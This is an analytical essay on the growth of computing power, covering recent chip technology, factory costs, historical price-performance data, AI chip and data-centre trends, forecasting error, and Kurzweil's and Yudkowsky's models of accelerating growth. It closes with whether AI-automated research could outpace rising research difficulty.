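On 25 June 2026, IBM announced what it called the first chip technology below 1 nm (IBM, 2026). Its "nanostack" design bonds two wafers so that one layer of transistors sits above the other, staggered like bricks (IBM Research, *What is a nanostack*). Because the layers start on separate wafers, each can use the material that suits its type of transistor. IBM says the design fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the 2 nm chip it unveiled in 2021, or about one doubling in five years.

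IBM projects that the new technology will offer either 50 percent more performance or 70 percent better energy efficiency than its 2 nm technology. Under Dennard scaling, one generation nearly tripled efficiency. If density doubles and efficiency improves by 70 percent, a chip running at the same speed gives off about 18 percent more heat per unit area. IBM Research also estimates that an AI chip built with the new technology could do six times as many operations per second as today's. Twice the density and 50 percent more speed would account for a factor of three. Some of the remaining factor of two may arise because today's AI chips mostly use processes older than 2 nm.

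IBM's experiments showed less than the headline suggests. They demonstrated the bonding, the use of different channel materials and a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, which turns a 1 into a 0. IBM also reported a 40 percent improvement in the scaling of on-chip memory, which has shrunk much more slowly than logic in recent generations. The company expects production in five years at the earliest. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's researchers still have to deal with thermal noise and fit the technology into existing systems.

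Other companies are working on the same idea. Samsung has demonstrated transistors stacked vertically, with gates 42 nm apart (Wang, 2026, *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*), and TSMC has built a test circuit of about 1,000 stacked transistors. Huawei already sells a phone chip that folds its logic into layers, though the transistors themselves are ordinary. 凤凰网 reports that the layering raised the chip's density by 53.5 percent, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

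### Rock's law

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, the investor who arranged Intel's first funding, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Much of the increase comes from the machines. One of the newest lithography machines costs about $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, and a factory needs many machines of many kinds. Few firms can keep paying for them, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main companies still competing to make the most advanced logic chips.

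Rising factory costs did not raise the factory cost per transistor while density rose faster. Over four years, the cost of a factory doubled but the number of transistors on each wafer quadrupled, so the factory cost per transistor halved. If density doubles only every seven years, as in imec's figures, each wafer carries only 49 percent more transistors after four years. The factory cost per transistor then rises by about a third, unless the factory also processes more wafers. On these numbers, Moore's argument from the cost per component would no longer hold.

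Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, can't continue for centuries either. A leading factory now costs roughly $20 billion, and the world economy produces about $120 trillion a year. At that rate of doubling, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output in about fifty years. Long before then, a chipmaker would do better to build more factories of the kind it already has, which would add to the world's computing capacity without improving the transistors.

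## How fast has computing grown, and how fast is it growing now?

Computing was growing quickly long before the first chip. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. He set one unit as the speed of a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated mechanical calculators mainly by how fast they added. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula combining speed, memory and the length of the numbers handled, and for later ones, standard benchmark programs.

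Errors could build up over such a long series of linked tests, so Nordhaus checked its modern end. A colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. Those times implied that the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Price-performance therefore doubled 43 times in 156 years, or once every 3.7 years on average, though no decade since 1945 matches that average. The table converts Nordhaus's rates into doubling times. Because the rates are logarithmic, dividing 69.3 by the percentage gives the exact doubling time in years.

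| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

The growth rate of computing before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best machines of that era worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and an abacus could still beat some of them. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus trusts the figures for only 12 of his 32 oldest technologies, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size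 is less than two doublings, which is far too small to obscure the change in growth rate that he dates to about 1944.

Fast growth began with vacuum tubes, two decades before Moore's article. Growth in the two decades after the article was the slowest since the Second World War. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

### Kurzweil's chart and Tuomi's objection

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew a better-known version of this history in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines built between 1900 and 1998. Kurzweil concluded that the doubling time had shrunk from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by the end of the century. He treated this as evidence for his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds itself up.

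Tuomi objected that even the semiconductor industry, where growth is best documented, had not followed a steady exponential curve. By his measurements, the doubling time for Intel's processors had lengthened, meaning that growth had slowed rather than accelerated. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the relevant measure was how much computing a dollar buys, which depends on the speed of transistors as well as their number. He also argued that integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so a slowdown in one technology did not mean that computing had slowed.

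Nordhaus's data partly support Kurzweil. Price-performance grew exponentially before the chip, and from 1985 it grew faster than the number of transistors. But growth did not accelerate smoothly over the century. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would mean steady growth of about 10,000-fold. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing hardly changed for most of those years and then fell steeply, so Kurzweil's three-year figure averages a long period of little change with a sudden improvement. Growth also slowed from 1965 to 1985. Kurzweil's final rate, one doubling a year, agrees with Nordhaus's for the same years, though Dennard scaling was still raising clock speeds then.

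### Ordinary processors since 2000

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using test results and launch prices for general-purpose processors (CPUs). The tests, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, measure how quickly a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Performance has improved about a hundredfold since 2000, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

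Improvement on single tasks slowed after about 2005, when clock speeds stalled. Chipmakers were adding cores, so the number of tasks completed kept growing at its earlier rate for another decade before its growth slowed too. The cost of computing is still falling fast, but less so since the mid-2010s. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change, so their dates are approximate. Most of their test results come from servers, not phones or home computers.

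Growth in transistor counts has slowed as well. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents data on CPUs from 1975 to 2025, taken from a database that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his firm built with colleagues at MIT. Koomey plotted the geometric mean of the number of transistors per chip for each year and compared the fitted trend with a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that "Moore's law is definitely slowing." Because he used an average, his trend describes typical chips, unlike Moore's 1975 chart. If growth has been slowing, the current rate is lower than the slope of a straight line fitted to all fifty years, because that line includes the faster early decades.

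In 2011, Koomey and his colleagues found that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per kilowatt-hour, had doubled about every 1.57 years since 1946. This trend is now called Koomey's law. Later analysis put the doubling time since 2000 at a little over two and a half years, which fits the end of Dennard scaling.

### The chips that run AI

Growth has been faster in graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the same calculation on many numbers at once. Nvidia first sold them for drawing images, and they are now the standard hardware for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures Nvidia's datacenter models from the mid-2000s to 2025. The last column below converts each doubling time into growth over a decade.

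| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | 127-fold |
| Speed, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years | 63-fold |
| Speed, 64-bit arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 6- to 29-fold |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years | about 8-fold |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 4-fold |
| Power use | about 15 years | 1.6-fold |

Nvidia's chips therefore have several doubling times, depending on the type of arithmetic. The company devoted more of its chips to the short numbers that AI uses and gave lower priority to the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, has fallen far behind, so a program that fetches a lot of data for each calculation speeds up by much less than 127-fold.

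Buyers also paid more for each chip. If 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years and price doubles every 5.03 years, 16-bit speed per dollar doubles every two years. Among each year's best GPUs, price and power rose almost twice as fast as across the whole range.

These rates are well below "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress named after the company's chief executive. Some versions of that law compare the 16-bit speed of an old chip with the 4-bit speed of a new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject this comparison because a 4-bit operation does less, and they found that using it nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further reductions.

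### Installed AI computing

Unlike these series, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* takes into account how many chips people buy. It estimates the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has doubled every nine months since 2024. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year, doubling every four and a half months, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

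Epoch AI measures the total in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the maximum number of 8-bit arithmetic operations per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips sold (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. The total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*) and 20.2 million by 31 March (Cottier 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*). The March total is equal to about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second.

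Growth in the installed total has slowed. The total grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate, and tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, doubling every 8.7 months. Because the total adds up all past sales, a slowdown in sales affects its growth with a delay. If growth has continued at 2.6-fold a year since March, the total was about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026.

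The upper end of most of Epoch's 90 percent ranges for individual chips and quarters is about twice the lower end. The count covers chips from the five largest AI chip designers and leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers. It includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired ones.

Peak 8-bit speed may not be the right thing to count. In the year when it grew 2.6-fold, Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Another widely quoted rate, fivefold a year, is for the computing used to train the most advanced language models. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, which add nothing to installed computing.

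The power draw is harder to estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives more than 10 gigawatts for the hardware counted in January. Epoch adds up the chips' maximum power ratings, but a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips because of cooling and other equipment. That makes 20 gigawatts or more, in line with the "tens of gigawatts" Epoch AI described in late 2025, which is comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State.

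OpenAI's disclosures allow a cross-check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 and estimates that this supported 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of March 2026 would need about 23 gigawatts. Running at full speed, they would use roughly 0.6 picojoules per 8-bit operation.

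### Better chips, more chips and more electricity

Epoch AI's quarterly figures on spending and performance per dollar show how much of the growth in AI computing came from better chips and how much from buying more chips. The table gives yearly totals in constant 2025 dollars.

| Change | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
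| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |
| 2023 to 2025 | × 5.0 | × 2.35 | × 11.8 |

Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the growth over 2024 and 2025 came from higher spending and one-third from better value. Spending accounted for nearly all of the growth in 2024, but better chips contributed slightly more than half in 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Chip counts are consistent with the dollar figures for the earlier period. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google add up to about 2.5 times as many AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 as a year before. The total computing power of the chips sold grew 2.6 times, and their total electricity use grew 2.7 times. Growth that year came from selling more of the same hardware, plus a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

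Over a longer period, more chips and faster chips contributed about equally to growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. The power these systems needed doubled every year.

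Epoch AI gives two inconsistent rates of improvement for the energy efficiency of leading AI chips on the same page. One is 40 percent a year, which would double efficiency in about two years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years. Its example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which is a doubling every two and a half years.

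Suppose energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years while installed computing grows 2.6-fold a year. Computing then doubles 1.38 times a year, and efficiency gains account for only 0.37 of those doublings. The other 1.01, nearly three-quarters of the growth, must come from using more electricity, so power use doubles about once a year.

OpenAI's growth depended even more on electricity. Its power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a factor of 9.5. Epoch AI estimates that its computing rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 16.5. Computing per watt therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.7, and electricity accounts for 80 percent of the doublings. Epoch derived the computing figures from the power figures, so they illustrate the split but are not independent evidence for it.

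Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the record power capacity at ten months. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, currently has the most computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion, which is under construction, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

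Only the gains in computing per dollar and per joule resemble Moore's law, and both measures take much longer than nine months to double. Since 2023, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3. That estimate is based on only twelve quarters of data and one change of chip generation. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years.

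Some of the improvement in each chip also comes from using more silicon. Nvidia was already making dies nearly as large as lithography machines can print, so for Blackwell it joined two dies in one package. Nvidia reports that the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one die and the Blackwell B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two. The number per chip rose 2.6-fold in two years, more than the doubling Moore's law predicts, but the number per die rose by only 30 percent.

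## How far ahead can the trend be projected?

Anyone who projects computing over centuries has to decide whether growth will slow as the easy improvements run out, continue at a steady pace, or speed up because better computers help design the next ones. People have forecast all three, and many of the dates they predicted have now passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

Predictions that progress would soon stop have mostly come too early. In November 1996, Leitl (1996) told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that computing was "in the saturation zone already". He complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and expected one more jump from massively parallel machines before photolithography reached its limits. Price-performance then doubled every 14 months for a decade, by Nordhaus's figures. Leitl was right about bandwidth, and parallel processors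 did become the main source of extra speed after 2005, but he dated the slowdown too early.

Jones (2000), in *NMR Quantum Computation*, reported an estimate that transistors would reach the ultimate limit of shrinking by about 2012. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, because he expected transistor features to be only a few atoms wide by then. Both dates have passed, as has 2021, the date in the industry's last roadmap, and neighbouring gates are still 48 nm apart. The 2012 and 2019 forecasts assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the old pace until they reached atomic size, but the pace slowed, which postponed the limit.

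Forecasts that growth would continue have failed too. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations a second) and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. An H100, among the fastest AI chips on sale that year, performs about a tenth as many operations per second, even at 8-bit precision, and costs far more than $1,000.

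At least one fifty-year forecast was close. In 1950 Alan Turing projected that computers would have a storage capacity of 10⁹ by 2000 (Zhang, 2022, *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*). Turing was counting binary digits, so this is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000.

### How forecast error grows with the horizon

Estimating how large an error to expect takes more than a handful of remembered forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured the error by making forecasts from past data as if they didn't know what came later. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one, they took six years of data, projected the average rate of change forward, and compared the result with actual costs. This gave 6,391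 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster has m years of past changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm is about

K² × (h + h²/m)

where K measures the size of a typical yearly shock. (For short records the formula needs an extra factor, which is close to 1 when m is 50.) The first term comes from future shocks. The second exists because the forecaster has only estimated the average rate, and any mistake in it repeats every year. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is the larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

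For transistors, Farmer and Lafond found that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.50 a year, which halves the price about every 17 months, and that K was 0.24. With 50 years of data, the bracket is 20 + 400/50 = 28 for a 20-year forecast and 200 + 40,000/50 = 1,000 for a 200-year forecast. Uncertainty about the average rate accounts for four-fifths of the 200-year figure.

Real errors were larger than this because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs nearly doubles the squared error, and it matched the test forecasts well. The table applies both versions to the price of a transistor, and the last column converts the larger error into years of progress.

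| Horizon | Predicted fall in price | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks | Equivalent delay or lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 22,000-fold | 3.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 3.5 years |
| 50 years | 7 × 10¹⁰-fold | 11-fold | 27-fold | 7 years |
| 200 years | 3 × 10⁴³-fold | 2,000-fold | 33,000-fold | 21 years |

The small error of 21 years over two centuries depends on the assumption that the average rate of progress and the size of the shocks never change. The tests covered forecasts only up to 20 years ahead. Beyond about 11 years, there were signs that progress was slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to check. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

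The formula's typical error of 27-fold over fifty years applies only while the same process continues. Nordhaus's history of computing includes a change in that process, when electronics replaced gears. Anyone who projected the pre-1945 rate of 0.6 percent a year would have expected computing to be about a quarter cheaper by 1995, but it became more than three billion times cheaper.

Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, which makes fast-moving technologies harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond guess that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

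### Progress that follows production

Moore's law, read as a forecast, makes progress depend on the calendar. An older rule makes it depend on how much people have built. Theodore Wright studied aircraft manufacture in 1936 and found that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. In symbols,

cost = B × X^(−w)

where X is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20 percent, the second unit costs 80 percent as much as the first, the fourth 64 percent and the eighth 51 percent. The usual explanation is that makers learn by doing.

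*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law against Moore's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only narrowly, because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, and under exponential growth the two laws make the same prediction. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, as Wright's law would have it, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, which is the exponential decline over time that Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reached the same conclusion with a better statistical model and 51 products. The two laws can be told apart only for products whose output has fluctuated a great deal, and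 the data included few of these.

Over centuries, Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts, because production can't grow exponentially for ever. Suppose the yearly output of chips has been doubling every two years and then levels off. Cumulative production then rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. It would double about six times in the next 200 years, instead of a hundred. If Wright's law is right, progress in chips would nearly stop, even if they hadn't reached a physical limit.

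Progress may also drive production, since a cheaper product sells more. Lafond and colleagues left this possibility out of their model, and they cite research on technologies that improved greatly while hardly anyone was making them. Production is therefore probably only one cause of progress. Even so, projecting from dates alone means assuming that people will keep buying, and higher spending has lately driven most of the growth in AI computing.

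### Ways of slowing down

The simplest model of growth that meets a ceiling is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start and t₀ is the time when N reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − N/L). At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is 1 percent slower than at the start, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent slower. Real data are too noisy to reveal such small changes, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows only that the ceiling is at least a few doublings away. A ceiling ten doublings away would look the same on the chart as one a hundred doublings away.

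The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis accept that individual technologies run into diminishing returns. They think exponential growth lasts because companies then switch to a new technology, so that successive S-curves add up to nearly a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They argue that growth has to be exponential in chips, whole systems and customer adoption, because faster chips are useless unless systems can keep up with them and customers adopt those systems. Computing suits this kind of growth unusually well, they note, because a chip consists of a huge number of identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many steps. By contrast, no engineer can double a car's fuel economy six times. Denning and Lewis expect the doubling to continue across several technologies for decades.

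Kurzweil made a similar argument from his five successive technologies. But for the trend to continue, each new technology has to arrive on time and improve enough on the last. If each one lasts 20 years and computing doubles every 18 months, each must end up about 10,000 times better than the one before. Two centuries of growth would need ten such technologies in a row.

In 2001 Kurzweil listed nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as candidates to succeed the flat chip. A quarter of a century later, flat silicon transistors still do nearly all the world's computing, and stacked logic, the closest of his candidates, is years from mass production. Several new kinds of permanent memory also looked promising around 2021, but the best known, 3D XPoint, has since been discontinued. Having many candidates helps less than it seems to if most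 of them fail.

Growth can also slow without approaching a definite limit. Zhang puts the current doubling time of transistor density at more than three years and fits the history with a curve in which the number of doublings grows in proportion to x/ln x, where x is the number of years since 1943. The curve understates the slowdown. By its formula, the doubling time lengthens by only about a quarter between 1965 and 2022, whereas Zhang says it rose from one year to more than three. Zhang bets only that the curve will hold for another 20 years.

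### More researchers for each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research it took to keep the doubling going. They divided the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that chip density doubled every two years throughout, so each researcher's contribution to the percentage growth in density fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline in research productivity of 6.8 percent a year.

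The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, productivity fell 8-fold. A broader measure showed a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gave a 347-fold fall, but that figure mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Any slowing of Moore's law strengthens the result, because it means the extra researchers produced less than a steady doubling.

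Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing some twenty times as many people to do that hardly looks like failing productivity. The objection is fair as a point about how much each researcher contributes. But the solar-system argument depends on continued percentage growth, so the relevant figure is the number of people needed for the next doubling.

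Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years while transistor density doubled 21.5 times, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If 100,000 people do this research today, keeping density doubling every two years would take 90 million researchers in a century and 80 billion in two centuries, about ten times the world's present population. If the number of researchers stopped growing instead, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last, and the first century would bring about 15 doublings instead of 50.

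Both calculations extrapolate a rate measured over four decades, and that rate may be getting worse. On imec's roadmap, logic density doubles only every seven years. Unless the industry is cutting its research, this means research productivity would fall by a further factor of at least 3.5.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil claims that technological progress is at least exponential because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He also claims that the rate of growth rises, because people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. His model has three quantities: computing power per dollar, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and total spending on computing. Power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power per dollar multiplied by spending.

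If spending is constant, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge does too, and knowledge grows as a double exponential. Kurzweil's equations lead to this result, although he solved them incorrectly and printed a solution whose exponent grows only with the square of time. Double exponential growth keeps accelerating but does not become infinite at any date. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean change too rapid for people today to follow.

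The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀(calculations per second) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2025. Measured growth has instead slowed, and even for AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled only about every two and a half years.

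The formula soon gives absurd results if it is extended further. By about 2152, $1,000 would buy more calculations per second than the total number of bits any civilization could ever process under Krauss and Starkman's limit. Kurzweil expected physical limits to matter "within a couple of centuries", so he would not have defended the formula that far.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computing and spending always adds the same percentage to knowledge. Bloom and colleagues found that it does not. Research spending on chips rose steeply for four decades, as the model requires. This should have accelerated growth, but the growth rate stayed the same at best because each step became harder.

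### Yudkowsky's series

In a November 1996 post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky, now known for his writing on the dangers of AI, gave a much shorter argument. He assumed that computer power doubles with every two years of research. If computers do the research, each doubling in their speed halves the time they need for the next one. Once machines match human researchers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Yudkowsky concluded that computer power "goes to infinity" after four years.

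The total time is

S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

Halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without its first term. So S − S/2 = 2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because each takes half as long as the one before. More generally, if the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is T/(1 − r), provided r is less than 1.

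The smooth curve N(t) = N(0)/(1 − t/4), with t in years, has the same doublings. It reaches twice the starting value after two years, four times after three and eight times after three and a half, and it becomes infinite at four years. Growth is called hyperbolic when, as here, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the size already reached. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and stays finite at every date.

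In Yudkowsky's (1998) series, the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twenty-first would take one minute, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new machines. Yudkowsky conceded that the series "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justifies an infinite run of doublings. He meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he thought real events would move faster because of nanotechnology and gains in intelligence, which the series leaves out.

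His dates were rough. In the version of his essay quoted in Hanson's *Singularity* (1998), computers would reach human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress. A later version put the singularity itself in 2021.

The choice of curve affects a long projection far more than the random errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. The first three rows below use a current doubling time of two years, while Kurzweil's formula has its own starting rate.

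| Assumption | Doublings in 200 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of researchers, with difficulty rising as Bloom and colleagues found | about 20 | 10⁶ |
| Zhang's slowing curve | about 90 | 10²⁷ |
| Steady doubling | 100 | 10³⁰ |
| Kurzweil's formula, 2026 to 2226 | about 980 | 10²⁹⁶ |
| Yudkowsky's series | infinitely many within four years | no finite value |

### Whether automated research can outpace rising difficulty

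Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Nobody knew enough in 1996 to rule this out. Work by Bloom and colleagues now provides a figure for chips, which supports Yudkowsky's view more than their paper's title suggests.

In the series, each doubling of computer power doubles the research effort. Based on the figures for 1971 to 2014, it also makes the next doubling 14 percent harder. Each doubling therefore takes 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the one before, instead of half as long. The total becomes 2/(1 − 0.57), or about 4.7 years, instead of four. Even if difficulty had risen as steeply as the figures for Intel alone imply, the total would be less than six years. The total is infinite only if each doubling makes the next at least twice as hard. Had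 difficulty risen that fast, the research effort would have grown three-million-fold over the 21.5 doublings that Bloom and colleagues studied, instead of 18-fold.

If research keeps getting harder at the measured rate, human researchers can't sustain the doubling for centuries, because their numbers can't keep growing. But the same rise in difficulty would barely delay researchers whose numbers or speed doubled with every generation of chips, so it isn't enough reason to doubt the series.

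Hanson (1996) raised two objections to Yudkowsky's argument. First, computer power is not the same thing as intelligence, so a machine that runs twice as fast may not be twice as good a researcher. Second, Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two years as the researchers experience them. Much of the work of improving chips is building and testing things, and a faster mind would still have to wait for the factory.

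Suppose that six months of the original two-year doubling time go on manufacturing and testing that thought cannot shorten, while the other 18 months halve with each doubling. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six. Growth becomes exponential again, with a shorter doubling time, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite. A 10²⁴-fold increase takes about 43 years, compared with 160 years at a steady two years per doubling and less than four if the full two years halve each time. In this example automation speeds growth up about fourfold in the long run. The speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the work is physical and on whether machines find ways to shorten that work.

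The feedback is not new, either. Sullivan (1998) objected on the same mailing list to the idea that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law, since engineers had long used each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next. The two-year doubling time already includes that help, and it did not shorten as the computers improved. This counts against any simple rule that faster computers mean faster progress. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace researchers, because people still made the decisions in Sullivan's example, and they did not get faster as their tools did.

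*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or even months. The claim covers research in general and does not depend on growth becoming infinite. If a decade of progress took one year, a two-year doubling of chip density would take about ten weeks.

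Based on the historical figures, a tenfold speed-up would initially need ten times the research effort. The difficulty would also rise ten times as fast, so the effort would then have to double about every year to maintain the pace. The world's installed AI computing has been growing faster than that, by 2.6-fold a year. If research effort grew in proportion to it, the speed-up could continue for a while. But nearly three-quarters of the growth in computing has come from using more electricity, and electricity use can't double every year for long. The calculation also assumes that ten times as many researchers make ten times the progress. Some of them would duplicate each other's work, and Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on how much this matters.

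If AI can do all of the research work, a large burst of progress is therefore compatible with the historical record. We can't infer its size from the past trend, and it might not last. Better research brings chips to their physical limits sooner, and after that, adding more researchers, whether human or AI, achieves little.

Industry could also grow without any new ideas. If machines can mine the materials, build the factories and run them, factories can produce more factories. Rising research difficulty does not slow this growth, because it only requires copying what exists. The doubling time is the time a set of factories takes to build an equal set, so the growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Hanson's equations for an economy in which computers can do all human work gave a doubling time on the order of months.

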